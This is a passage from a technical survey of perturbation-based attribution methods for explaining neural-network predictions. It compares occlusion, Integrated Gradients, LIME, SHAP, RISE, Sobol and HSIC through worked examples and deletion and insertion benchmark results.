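Occlusion measures the effect of covering each feature alone while the rest stay in place, whereas IG divides the joint effect among the features. A reader could wrongly conclude from occlusion's two zeros that neither feature matters, when covering both removes the entire output. IG gives the same scores for both functions, so a reader can't tell from them whether one feature would have been enough.

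### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned this difference into a measurable property. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features, the scores add up to the fall in the output when all of them are removed together:

Σ Rᵢ over the features in S = f(x) − f(x with every feature in S set to zero)

Occlusion of single features satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. IG satisfies Sensitivity-N, where N is the total number of features, because this is the same as completeness. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), no pair of scores could satisfy both properties, because Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0 and Sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1.

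They conclude that the five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods coincide. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model contains two features that interact, but x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear and its features do not interact. At (1, 1), occlusion and IG both assign 1 to each feature, which satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n, while gradient × input assigns 2 to each. For occlusion and IG, the condition is therefore that the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Deep networks rarely meet this condition either, so in practice one number per feature still cannot describe the effect of removing every possible combination of features.

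The sum of a method's scores for a set of features can still come close to the fall in the output when those features are removed. To test this, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of n features for each of about 1,000 inputs per dataset, removed each set and calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores and the fall in the output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features. The networks classified handwritten digits, small colour images, ImageNet photographs and film reviews.

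- Occlusion matched the output best when few features were removed, and its correlation declined steadily as n grew. IG and DeepLIFT were better for large sets.
- DeepLIFT usually came close to IG at a fraction of the cost. It failed on a recurrent network that multiplies internal signals together, where its scores no longer add up to the change in the output.
- On Inception v3, the largest network, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score.
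- On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was nearly perfect for almost every n. Each word apparently contributed about the same amount regardless of its context.

Occlusion leads at n = 1 because the test there repeats the calculation that produced its scores. Its steady decline as n increases is more informative. The test is also weaker for photographs, because it removes random sets of pixels scattered over the image. These seldom cover a whole ear or wheel, so the test reveals little about the regions that people usually want explained.

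### Covered images are unlike the training images

A network needs a number in every input position, so an experimenter who removes a pixel has to replace it with something. A photograph with a grey square in the middle is unlike anything in most training sets. The network's score may fall because the square hides useful information, or because the network responds unpredictably to strange images. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to tests that remove pixels, and said that no test they could think of separated the effects of a strange input from the faults of the network or of the attribution method. This was a large part of why they relied on axioms.

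How strong the objection is depends on the network. Simonyan and colleagues set random parts of their images to zero during training, so covered photographs would have been fairly similar to their network's training images. Retraining an existing network on covered images would also weaken the objection, but it would produce a different network from the one that needs explaining.

Grey is also a possible colour for a real object, so a replacement can add evidence as well as remove it. This complicates one of Ancona and colleagues' examples, in which IG gave high scores to the blank centre of a handwritten zero and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in order of score, the pixels ranked highest by occlusion changed the output faster for the first 20 or so, and IG's had more effect after that. They reasonably took this as another case of joint effects, in which removing one pixel in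 the hole hardly matters but removing many does. But their pixel values ran from −1 for background to 1 for ink, so setting the blank pixels to zero turned them mid-grey and filled the hole with faint ink. If they had used −1 as the baseline, every blank pixel would have scored 0 under both methods.

### Better replacements

Researchers tried to find a more natural-looking replacement for the covered pixels. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues covered patches with random pixel values in 2014. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues filled each patch with values sampled to fit the surrounding pixels and averaged the network's predictions over the samples. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, report that this took 70 minutes per explanation on VGG-16. Ancona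 and colleagues judged this only marginally better than using a fixed value.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, and Samek and colleagues mention it as a way to avoid visible artefacts. However, the score then measures only the information that the rest of the picture could not supply. If the generative model paints a convincing eye back into a dog's face, the classifier's output may hardly fall, even though the classifier relies on eyes.

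Blurring is a simpler compromise, since it removes detail without adding hard edges or new objects. Fong and Vedaldi combined it with a search for the best region to remove. Trying every possible region is impossible, and Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) make the same point about combinations of features in general in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*. Even if an image of 224 by 224 pixels is cut into 49 squares, there are more than 500 trillion ways to cover some of them.

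Their method, meaningful perturbation, learns a mask with a value mᵤ for each pixel u. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 blurs it completely. The search minimises

λ × Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + f(x blurred according to m)

The first term penalizes the area removed, and the second is the class score that remains. The best mask therefore covers a small region whose removal greatly reduces the score. Gradient descent can find this mask because the blur varies smoothly with m. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as IG with 300 steps. The masks resemble the gates that Mozer and Smolensky placed on units, but this method actually closes the gates.

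Optimisation made the problem of unnatural inputs worse at first. The formula rewards any small change that lowers the score, including one that merely triggers an error in the network. In one early result, the mask had intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, a mask using a constant colour instead of blur added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi responded by learning a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring values and shifting the mask by a few random pixels at each step. These measures favour simple shapes that still lower the score when shifted slightly.

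They then checked that the masks did not depend on blur. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, simplified versions of the masks also lowered the score quickly when the region was filled with a constant colour or noise instead of blurred. This is good evidence that the masks found important regions, because the three replacements are unnatural in different ways, but it does not rule out that the score fell because all three are unnatural.

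Direct edits to the image can also test other methods' results. In a photograph of a truck, a gradient-like method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, perhaps because spoons appear more often than jars in the training pictures with that label.

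Fong and Vedaldi also compared how well the heatmaps located objects. In one test, they used the heatmaps to draw boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the other, they checked whether each heatmap's hottest point fell on the object in about 20,000 photographs from the COCO collection.

| Method | Box error, using the best of three ways to draw boxes | Hottest point on the object |
|---|---|---|
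| Gradient saliency map | 41.7% | 36.4% |
| Occlusion with a grey square | 48.6% | 44.5% |
| Meaningful perturbation | 43.1% | 37.5% |

Of the three methods, occlusion was the best at pointing but the worst at drawing boxes. Its coarse maps may explain this, since they can peak in the right place without showing where an object ends. Replacing the grey square with a more natural soft-edged, blurred circle raised its pointing score only to 45.4%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their method to excel, because it looks for the smallest sufficient part rather than the whole object. Neither test measures faithfulness, since a heatmap that correctly marked the spoon would count as an error.

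To set the size penalty λ, the experimenter must decide how to weigh the mask's area against the fall in the score. Fong and colleagues' follow-up method, extremal perturbations, instead fixes the area in advance and searches for the mask of that size with the greatest effect.

### Baselines and paths

IG also evaluates the network on artificial inputs. With a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the photograph. They keep its outlines, so they are probably less strange than a photograph with a square cut out of it. But the path starts at a completely black image, and the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for that black image. In text, the zero vector used as a baseline doesn't correspond to any word.

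Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no trace of any object. A low score is not enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions measured from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet these conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues lean towards black for its appearance, since it can give cleaner pictures of edges.

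The choice of baseline can determine whether two methods agree. If the baseline in the two small functions above moves from (0, 0) to (½, ½), occlusion and IG both give x₁ and x₂ scores of 0 each for min(1, x₁ + x₂) and ½ each for max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The methods agree because each function is linear between the new baseline and the input, which leaves no interaction between x₁ and x₂ to divide.

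The scores also depend on the path from baseline to input, though any path along which the features move steadily gives scores that satisfy completeness. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with baseline (0, 0), if x₁ moves to 1 before x₂ moves, x₁ gets all the credit because the output has already reached 1. Reversing the order gives all the credit to x₂. Occlusion's score for a feature is the change in output over the last leg of a path on which that feature moves last, so both features score 0.

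Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that play the same role and have the same values. Shapley values, which average over all possible orders of changing the features one at a time, also treat such features equally but can give different results. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), IG gives x₁ the whole output of 1, while the average over orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective", but they suspect that changing features one at a time could produce artefacts, because it mixes input and baseline values in combinations unlike the training data. The same objection applies to occlusion.

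Later work found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved four replacement results, each showing that IG is the only method in a certain class to satisfy a particular set of axioms. These results strengthen the case for IG's straight-line path, but the user still has to supply a baseline.

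Averaging over many baselines reduces the dependence on any single one. Expected Gradients does this for IG, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, though someone must still choose which baselines to include. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline according to the difference one wants to measure. For a network that classifies DNA, they shuffled the letters of each sequence many times and averaged the scores over the shuffled versions. Each version contains the same letters as the original, so the scores measure the effect of their order.

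## Estimating importance from random masks, 2016 to 2026

Random masks are a compromise between covering one patch at a time, which cannot show how features act together, and covering every combination of patches, which takes far too many forward passes. The experimenter covers a random selection of regions, runs the network, repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and uses statistics to estimate how much each region contributed to the output.

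The methods that do this share four steps:

1. Divide the image into n regions, either the cells of a grid or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Draw N random masks. Each mask z is a list of n numbers, where 1 keeps a region and 0 covers it.
3. Run the network on each masked image and record the output f(z).
4. Combine the N masks and N outputs into one score per region.

They differ mainly in the last step, and all of them need only the network's outputs.

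Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog" if the snout and at least one eye are visible, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible masks of the snout and two eyes, and three of them give an output of 1: the one that keeps everything and the two that keep the snout and one eye. Occlusion gives the snout a score of 1 and each eye a score of 0, because covering one eye leaves the other visible and the output unchanged.

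### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as attributions. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

The sum runs over the sampled masks, and wᵢ is the score of region i. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more weight to masked images closer to the original, where D is their distance from it and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits how many regions can have a nonzero score, so that a person can read the result. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues used superpixels and kept ten of them.

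LIME's scores depend on σ. In the dog example, a very large σ makes all eight masks count equally, and a region's score is then the average output with the region visible minus the average output with it covered. The snout scores ¾ − 0 = ¾ and each eye scores ½ − ¼ = ¼. A very small σ leaves only the original and the masks that cover a single region, and LIME then gives the same scores as occlusion, 1 for the snout and 0 for each eye. LIME's scores also lack completeness, since those for the very large σ add up to 1¼, more than the total change in output of 1.

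Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's scores are faithful by training classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. This supports removing several features at once, although these classifiers were much simpler than a deep network.

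In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who looked at its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped people find a planted fault, but the experiment tested no other explanation method, so a saliency map might have helped as much.

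LIME cannot describe a property that is not confined to one region of an image. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that covering superpixels would not reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. For an image, the regions are the members and the output is the payoff. Imagine starting from a fully covered image and uncovering the regions one at a time. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in output when it is uncovered, taken over all possible orders:

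φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of regions that excludes i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the output when only those regions are visible. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Three regions can be uncovered in six orders. Uncovering the snout raises the output from 0 to 1 whenever at least one eye is already visible, which happens in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each eye raises the output only in the order where it comes second, after the snout, so each gets 1/6. The three values add up to 1.

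Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and several other methods all explain an output with a linear function of which features are present. They proved that, among such explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three properties together:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the constant term add up to the output, which is a form of completeness.
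- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score does not fall.

They also found that LIME's linear fit gives exactly the Shapley values if it uses a particular weight for each mask, no penalty for complexity, and all the masks. This version is KernelSHAP, and its weight for a mask that keeps k of the n regions is

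π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from n. The weight is infinite for the fully covered and fully visible images, which forces the linear model to match both outputs exactly.

In the dog example, n = 3 and the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. The fully covered image gives 0, so the constant term is 0, and the fully visible image gives 1, so φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 1, with φ₁ for the snout. The squared errors for the six masks are:

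| Visible regions | Output | Squared error | Simplified, using the total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 0 | φ₁² | φ₁² |
| Left eye | 0 | φ₂² | φ₂² |
| Right eye | 0 | φ₃² | φ₃² |
| Snout and left eye | 1 | (φ₁ + φ₂ − 1)² | φ₃² |
| Snout and right eye | 1 | (φ₁ + φ₃ − 1)² | φ₂² |
| Both eyes | 0 | (φ₂ + φ₃)² | (1 − φ₁)² |

The eyes play the same role, so φ₂ = φ₃ = (1 − φ₁)/2. Substituting this makes the total φ₁² + 2(1 − φ₁)², which is smallest when φ₁ = 2/3. The eyes then get 1/6 each, as before.

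This calculation used every mask. An exact Shapley value for n regions needs 2ⁿ outputs, because the formula includes every set of regions and any set could give an unexpected output. Three regions need 8 forward passes, 20 need about a million, and 49 need 563 trillion. Lundberg and Lee avoid this for linear functions and for the maximum of several inputs by using the known form of the function, but there is no such general shortcut for deep networks.

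KernelSHAP therefore fits the linear model to a sample of masks. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that it makes sense to draw masks in proportion to their weights, because most contribute little to the result. With 49 regions, a mask that keeps one region has a weight of 1/49, while one that keeps 24 has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵. The older method estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders and averaging the changes. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the linear fit was much more accurate than the older method on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of 100.

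Shapley values still depend on what replaces a covered feature. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average output over the values the covered features could take, given the visible ones. Nobody knows the distribution of those values for photographs, so users assume that the features are independent or fill in a fixed value, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

### RISE, deletion and insertion

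Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a simpler calculation. RISE averages the masks, weighting each one by the score of the image it leaves:

S(u) = [ 1 / (p × N) ] × Σₖ f(x masked by zₖ) × zₖ(u)

Here u is a pixel, zₖ(u) is how much of it mask k keeps, and p is the average value of the masks. As Covert and Lundberg explain, if the masks contain only zeros and ones, this is the average output over the masked images in which the pixel is visible.

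RISE makes each mask by drawing a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability ½, enlarging it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cropping it at a random position. Covering individual pixels at random would need far more samples and could make the network respond erratically. The smooth enlargement avoids hard edges, and the random crop varies where the cell boundaries fall. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper classifier.

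In the dog example, RISE gives the snout ¾ and each eye ½. A patch of background with no effect on the output would score 3/8, the overall average output, rather than 0. Subtracting 3/8 from each score and doubling the result gives ¾ for the snout and ¼ for each eye, the same scores as LIME with equal weights. The two methods therefore rank the regions identically when both use all the masks with equal weight.

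The missing zero causes problems when an object fills nearly the whole picture. Almost every masked image then gets a similar score, and the heatmap is little more than the average of the masks. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) shows that RISE produces almost the same map for all such images. More generally, explanations built on unnatural inputs can mislead. The paper addresses both problems with a modified method, RISE+, which outperformed RISE on all of the paper's four measures on ImageNet.

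Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two scores for testing attributions without asking people where the object is:

- Deletion: remove pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plot the probability of the class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under the curve. Lower is better, because removing the important pixels should make the probability fall quickly.
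- Insertion: start from a blurred image and restore pixels in the same order. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better.

For insertion, the paper starts from a blurred image, because an oval region restored on a plain background can look like a balloon, and blurring avoids the hard edge. For deletion, it uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

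"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compared RISE with occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM highlights regions using the activity of a network's last convolutional layer and the gradients of the class score with respect to that activity.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
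| Occlusion, 64 × 64 pixel square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME, 1,000 masks | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE, 4,000 or 8,000 masks | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE led on every score, but it used four to eight times as many masks as LIME, so the table does not show which would score higher with the same number of masks. Both scores also involve covering parts of an image, as RISE does, which may favour it over Grad-CAM. Petsiuk and colleagues did not include saliency maps or IG in this comparison.

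### Sobol and HSIC attribution

An average can hide interactions. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, borrowed a measure from engineering, the total Sobol index, which asks how much the output still varies when region i changes and all the others stay fixed:

Tᵢ = E[ Var(f | all regions except i) ] / Var(f)

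The variance in the numerator comes from changing region i alone. The average E runs over random settings of the other regions, so the index includes the region's own effect and all its interactions with other regions.

In the dog example, the snout affects the output whenever at least one eye is visible, which happens in ¾ of the settings. An eye affects it only when the snout is visible and the other eye is covered, which happens in ¼. Dividing the average variance each part causes by the total variance gives 0.80 for the snout and 0.27 for each eye. The first-order index, which leaves out interactions, gives 0.60 and 0.07, so most of an eye's importance depends on what else is visible.

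To estimate the index, Fel and colleagues draw two sets of N masks, A and B. For each region i, they copy every mask in A and replace only its value for region i with the value from B. The estimate is

Tᵢ ≈ [ 1 / (2N) ] × Σⱼ ( f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ) )² / Var(f)

where Cⱼ is the altered copy of Aⱼ. This takes N × (n + 2) forward passes. With N = 32 and a grid of 11 × 11 regions, that is 3,936. The masks can take any value between 0 and 1, which darkens a region partly instead of covering it, and the researchers spread them more evenly than ordinary random numbers would. The index has no sign, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. A variant takes the sign from occlusion.

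On ImageNet, the total index, which includes interactions, had a lower (better) deletion score than the first-order index on all four networks. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.121, compared with 0.170 for the first-order index.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduced the number of passes with a different statistic, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It compares every pair of masks. If pairs that treat region i the same way also tend to have similar outputs, the output depends on region i. The formula is

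HSICᵢ = trace(Kᵢ H L H) / (N − 1)²

Kᵢ is an N × N table of how similar each pair of masks is at region i, and L is the same kind of table for the network's outputs under those masks. H subtracts the row and column averages. Every mask provides information about all the regions, so the method needs N passes, while Sobol needs N × (n + 2) for an error of the same order. Novello and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid, with 764 masks in a fast version and 1,536 in a more accurate one.

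However, HSIC can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Novello and colleagues describe a function with two such inputs, where each one's HSIC is zero but the total Sobol index would detect both. To find these interactions, they compute HSIC for pairs of regions from the same passes and subtract the two individual scores. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They picked the images that showed such effects, and many images had no significant interactions.

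The methods give different numbers for the same eight masks, though they all agree that the snout matters most:

| Method | Snout | Each eye | Region with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sobol, total index | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0 |
| HSIC, relative to one eye | 9 | 1 | 0 |

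Both papers also compared their methods with saliency maps and IG. The results for ResNet-50 are below. The 2021 tests used a slightly different version of the network and replaced deleted pixels with grey, while the 2022 tests used black.

| Method | Deletion, Fel and colleagues | Deletion, Novello and colleagues | Insertion, Novello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.174 | 0.158 | 0.357 |
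| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.138 | 0.386 |
| LIME | not tested | 0.186 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | not tested | 0.185 | 0.480 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | not tested | 0.105 | 0.481 |

On deletion, IG is competitive with the best masking methods. In 2021 it scored slightly worse than Sobol on ResNet-50 but better on the other three networks. On insertion it scores far worse than RISE and HSIC. Novello and colleagues observe that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones, which probably explains why RISE scores best on insertion and HSIC on deletion. IG marks scattered pixels, so its poor insertion score may partly reflect how fine its map is.

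Two of the results look doubtful. The Sobol deletion scores are identical in both papers for all four networks, while the other methods' scores changed, so Novello and colleagues may have copied the Sobol scores instead of repeating the test. Fel and colleagues also report a deletion score of 0.350 for occlusion, worse than the 0.235 for removing pixels at random. Petsiuk and colleagues found occlusion only slightly worse than Grad-CAM, so the problem is probably in the 2021 test's implementation of occlusion.

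### What an explanation costs

The table lists the number of passes needed for one explanation of a 224 × 224 image. Novello and colleagues measured the first set of times, and Fel and colleagues measured the second. Both used ResNet-50 but ran it on different graphics processors.

| Method | Passes | Time, 2022 | Time, 2021 | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.36 s | 0.03 s | Gradients |
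| IG, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1.02 s (steps not stated) | none | Gradients |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 197 forward, including the original | none | none | Outputs |
| LIME | 1,000 forward in the RISE comparison | 6.48 s (masks not stated) | none | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | As many forward as the user chooses | 4.10 s (masks not stated) | none | Outputs |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward | 8.43 s | 13.19 s | Outputs |
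| Sobol | 3,936 forward | 5.25 s | 6.38 s | Outputs |
| HSIC | 764 or 1,536 forward | 0.96 or 1.67 s | none | Outputs |

Novello and colleagues conclude that the fast version of HSIC takes less time than IG, but the measured times only weakly support this. SmoothGrad took 0.06 seconds to average 80 gradients, while a single saliency map took 0.36 seconds, so some of the times for gradient methods probably include setting up the computation. Judging by HSIC's times, a forward pass takes a little over a millisecond. IG with 50 steps should then need only about 0.2 seconds, even if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one.

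The advantage over other masking methods is more convincing because it follows from the number of passes. HSIC with 764 masks needs about a tenth as many passes as RISE with 8,000.

### Sampling error

RISE uses random masks, so two runs on the same photograph give different maps, whereas a saliency map is the same every time. Suppose the outputs for the masked images have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each region is visible in half of the N masks. The difference between the average output with and without a region then has a standard error of about 0.6/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. The error is 0.019 with 1,000 masks and 0.007 with 8,000, so a region whose true effect is 0.01 would be undetectable with 1,000 masks and barely detectable with 8,000.

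For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, Fel and colleagues made a reference map with 10,000 passes per method and checked how closely maps with fewer passes matched its ranking of the regions. After 1,000 passes, the rank correlation was 0.80 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 for Sobol but only 0.73 for RISE.

Even so, Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE's average deletion score on ResNet-50 varied by only 0.0005 across three runs. The two findings are compatible because averaging over a dataset cancels the errors in individual maps, and because a rank correlation counts regions with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the map for any one photograph is reliable. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps in which RISE found the object but left noise in the background, partly because of limited sampling.

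LIME has the same problem, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that its fitting procedure has more than one source of uncertainty. Rerunning the method with new masks is a simple check on sampling error, but it cannot detect a poor choice of regions or replacement colour.

### Fewer masks or better regions

The easiest way to reduce computation is to use fewer masks. Fel and colleagues found that halving Sobol's passes from 3,936 to 1,968 raised its deletion score on ResNet-50 only from 0.121 to 0.123. With 492 passes, the score rose to 0.151, still better than the saliency map's 0.174.

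Hierarchical perturbation removes the randomness. It covers large regions first, then divides only the important ones into smaller pieces, so it runs few passes on empty background. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduced the method and reports maps at least as good as those of other methods that need only outputs, computed more than 20 times faster. But the method cannot detect a pair of distant features that matter more together than separately. In the dog example, covering either eye alone would change nothing, as with occlusion.

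The choice of regions may matter more than any of these formulas. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (2024) compared ways of dividing the image, smoothing the masks and computing the scores, and found that the first two affected explanation quality more than the third. RISE's method of enlarging a coarse grid does not work with superpixels, so the experiments softened the edges with a Gaussian blur, which works for regions of any shape.

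Earlier results fit this conclusion. When Novello and colleagues changed HSIC's grid from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 on MobileNetV2, its insertion score fell from 0.402 to 0.340, while its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090. With a 7 × 7 grid, the insertion scores of HSIC, LIME and KernelSHAP on that network were all between 0.381 and 0.392. Grid size thus affected insertion scores more than the choice among these three methods did.

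More recent methods search for the best regions instead of averaging over random ones. A greedy search tries each region alone, keeps the one that gives the highest score, then tries adding each of the others, and repeats until all are ranked. With 64 regions this takes about 4,100 passes, and an early mistake can affect the whole ranking. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced two ways to find a better starting point. CoPAIR groups the regions into larger blocks and tests promising pairs of blocks. TRACE draws random masks that keep exactly k regions, selects the best-scoring ones, makes their regions more likely in the next round, and repeats.

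On ResNet-101, starting the greedy search from TRACE's best mask raised the insertion score for correctly classified images from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the passes from about 4,080 to 3,730. On a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, CoPAIR raised the score from 0.668 to 0.704 with 3,390 passes. The new starting points improved insertion at the expense of deletion, which worsened from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101.

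These methods also score high on insertion partly because of how they choose regions. The search picks regions that raise the output when only those regions are visible, and the insertion score measures nearly the same thing. High scores show that the search works well, but they are weaker evidence that its maps explain the network better than IG does.

Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE to models that answer questions about images, in cases where the model had been wrong about whether an object was present. A single mask from TRACE led to the right answer in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. IGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a mask, did so in 196 and 211 cases. Such masks are useful for correcting errors, but they do not necessarily show why the model first gave the wrong answer.

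### Closed models and language models

Masks suit models that a company offers only over the internet, but the user of such a model can also estimate its gradient. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and compute

ĝ(x) = [ 1 / (Nσ²) ] × Σₖ f(x + εₖ) × εₖ

Here εₖ is the noise in copy k and σ is its standard deviation. If brightening a pixel tends to raise the output, noise that brightens it will coincide with higher outputs, and that pixel's average will be positive. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough copies, the result equals the average gradient over noisy inputs. The method therefore computes the signed version of SmoothGrad without a backward pass.

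The method needs many noisy copies because each one supplies a single output, while the gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 entries. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 100% when they point in the same direction. It was 7.8% with 1,000 copies, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000. Adding noise to only one block of the image at a time, with each block 10% of the image's size, raised the similarity to 38.5%.

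Maps made from these rough estimates still scored better than maps made from true gradients. On ResNet-18, IG with true gradients had a deletion score of 11.9% and an insertion score of 62.2%. With estimated gradients, the scores were 10.3% and 64.8%, also better than RISE's 13.3% and 60.3%. Zhang and colleagues think the noise smooths out erratic gradients. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, a good deletion or insertion score does not show that the estimate is close to the gradient.

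They then applied the method to GPT-Vision, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images in text. The method needs a numeric score, so they compared each answer with a reference. For more complex questions, they used a second, open model to measure how close the two were in meaning. In one example, GPT-Vision had to say which of two cars was slower and wrongly chose the left one. The map highlighted the left car and almost nothing on the right. For simple classification, they asked GPT-Vision to name a category and measured its distance from the reference category in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. For a picture with many sheep, the map missed some of them. These few demonstrations have no deletion or insertion scores, and the maps depend on the scoring method as well as on GPT-Vision.

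Fel and colleagues removed words from film reviews, instead of regions from images, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. A lower result means a faster fall, which is better. On BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether reviews were positive, occluding single words scored 0.531, compared with 0.598 for the signed Sobol index and 0.689 for IG. Sobol's masks removed about half the words at a time, which often took out the critical ones together. Occlusion, the simplest method, can therefore be the best for short texts in which a few words decide the outcome, although Sobol reached 0.527 when Fel and colleagues changed its masks to remove far fewer words.

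Whole documents can serve as regions too. If a language model answers a question from several source texts, an experimenter can repeatedly remove random sets of them, record the probability of the original answer each time, and fit a linear model as in LIME. This takes many passes for every answer. A learned predictor does most of that computation in advance. It is trained on many such removals to predict their effect from quantities the model computes anyway, such as how strongly its internal units connect each word of the answer to each source. It can then score the sources for a new answer without removing them. However, those internal quantities are not accessible in closed models, and the predictions may fail on texts unlike those used in training, so it is worth checking a sample of them by removing the source.

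## Randomising the weights to test an explanation, from 2018

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases that learning. An explanation of what the network learned should then change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build a test now called the model parameter randomisation test. It perturbs weights, as weight ablation does, but it evaluates the explanation method instead of the network.

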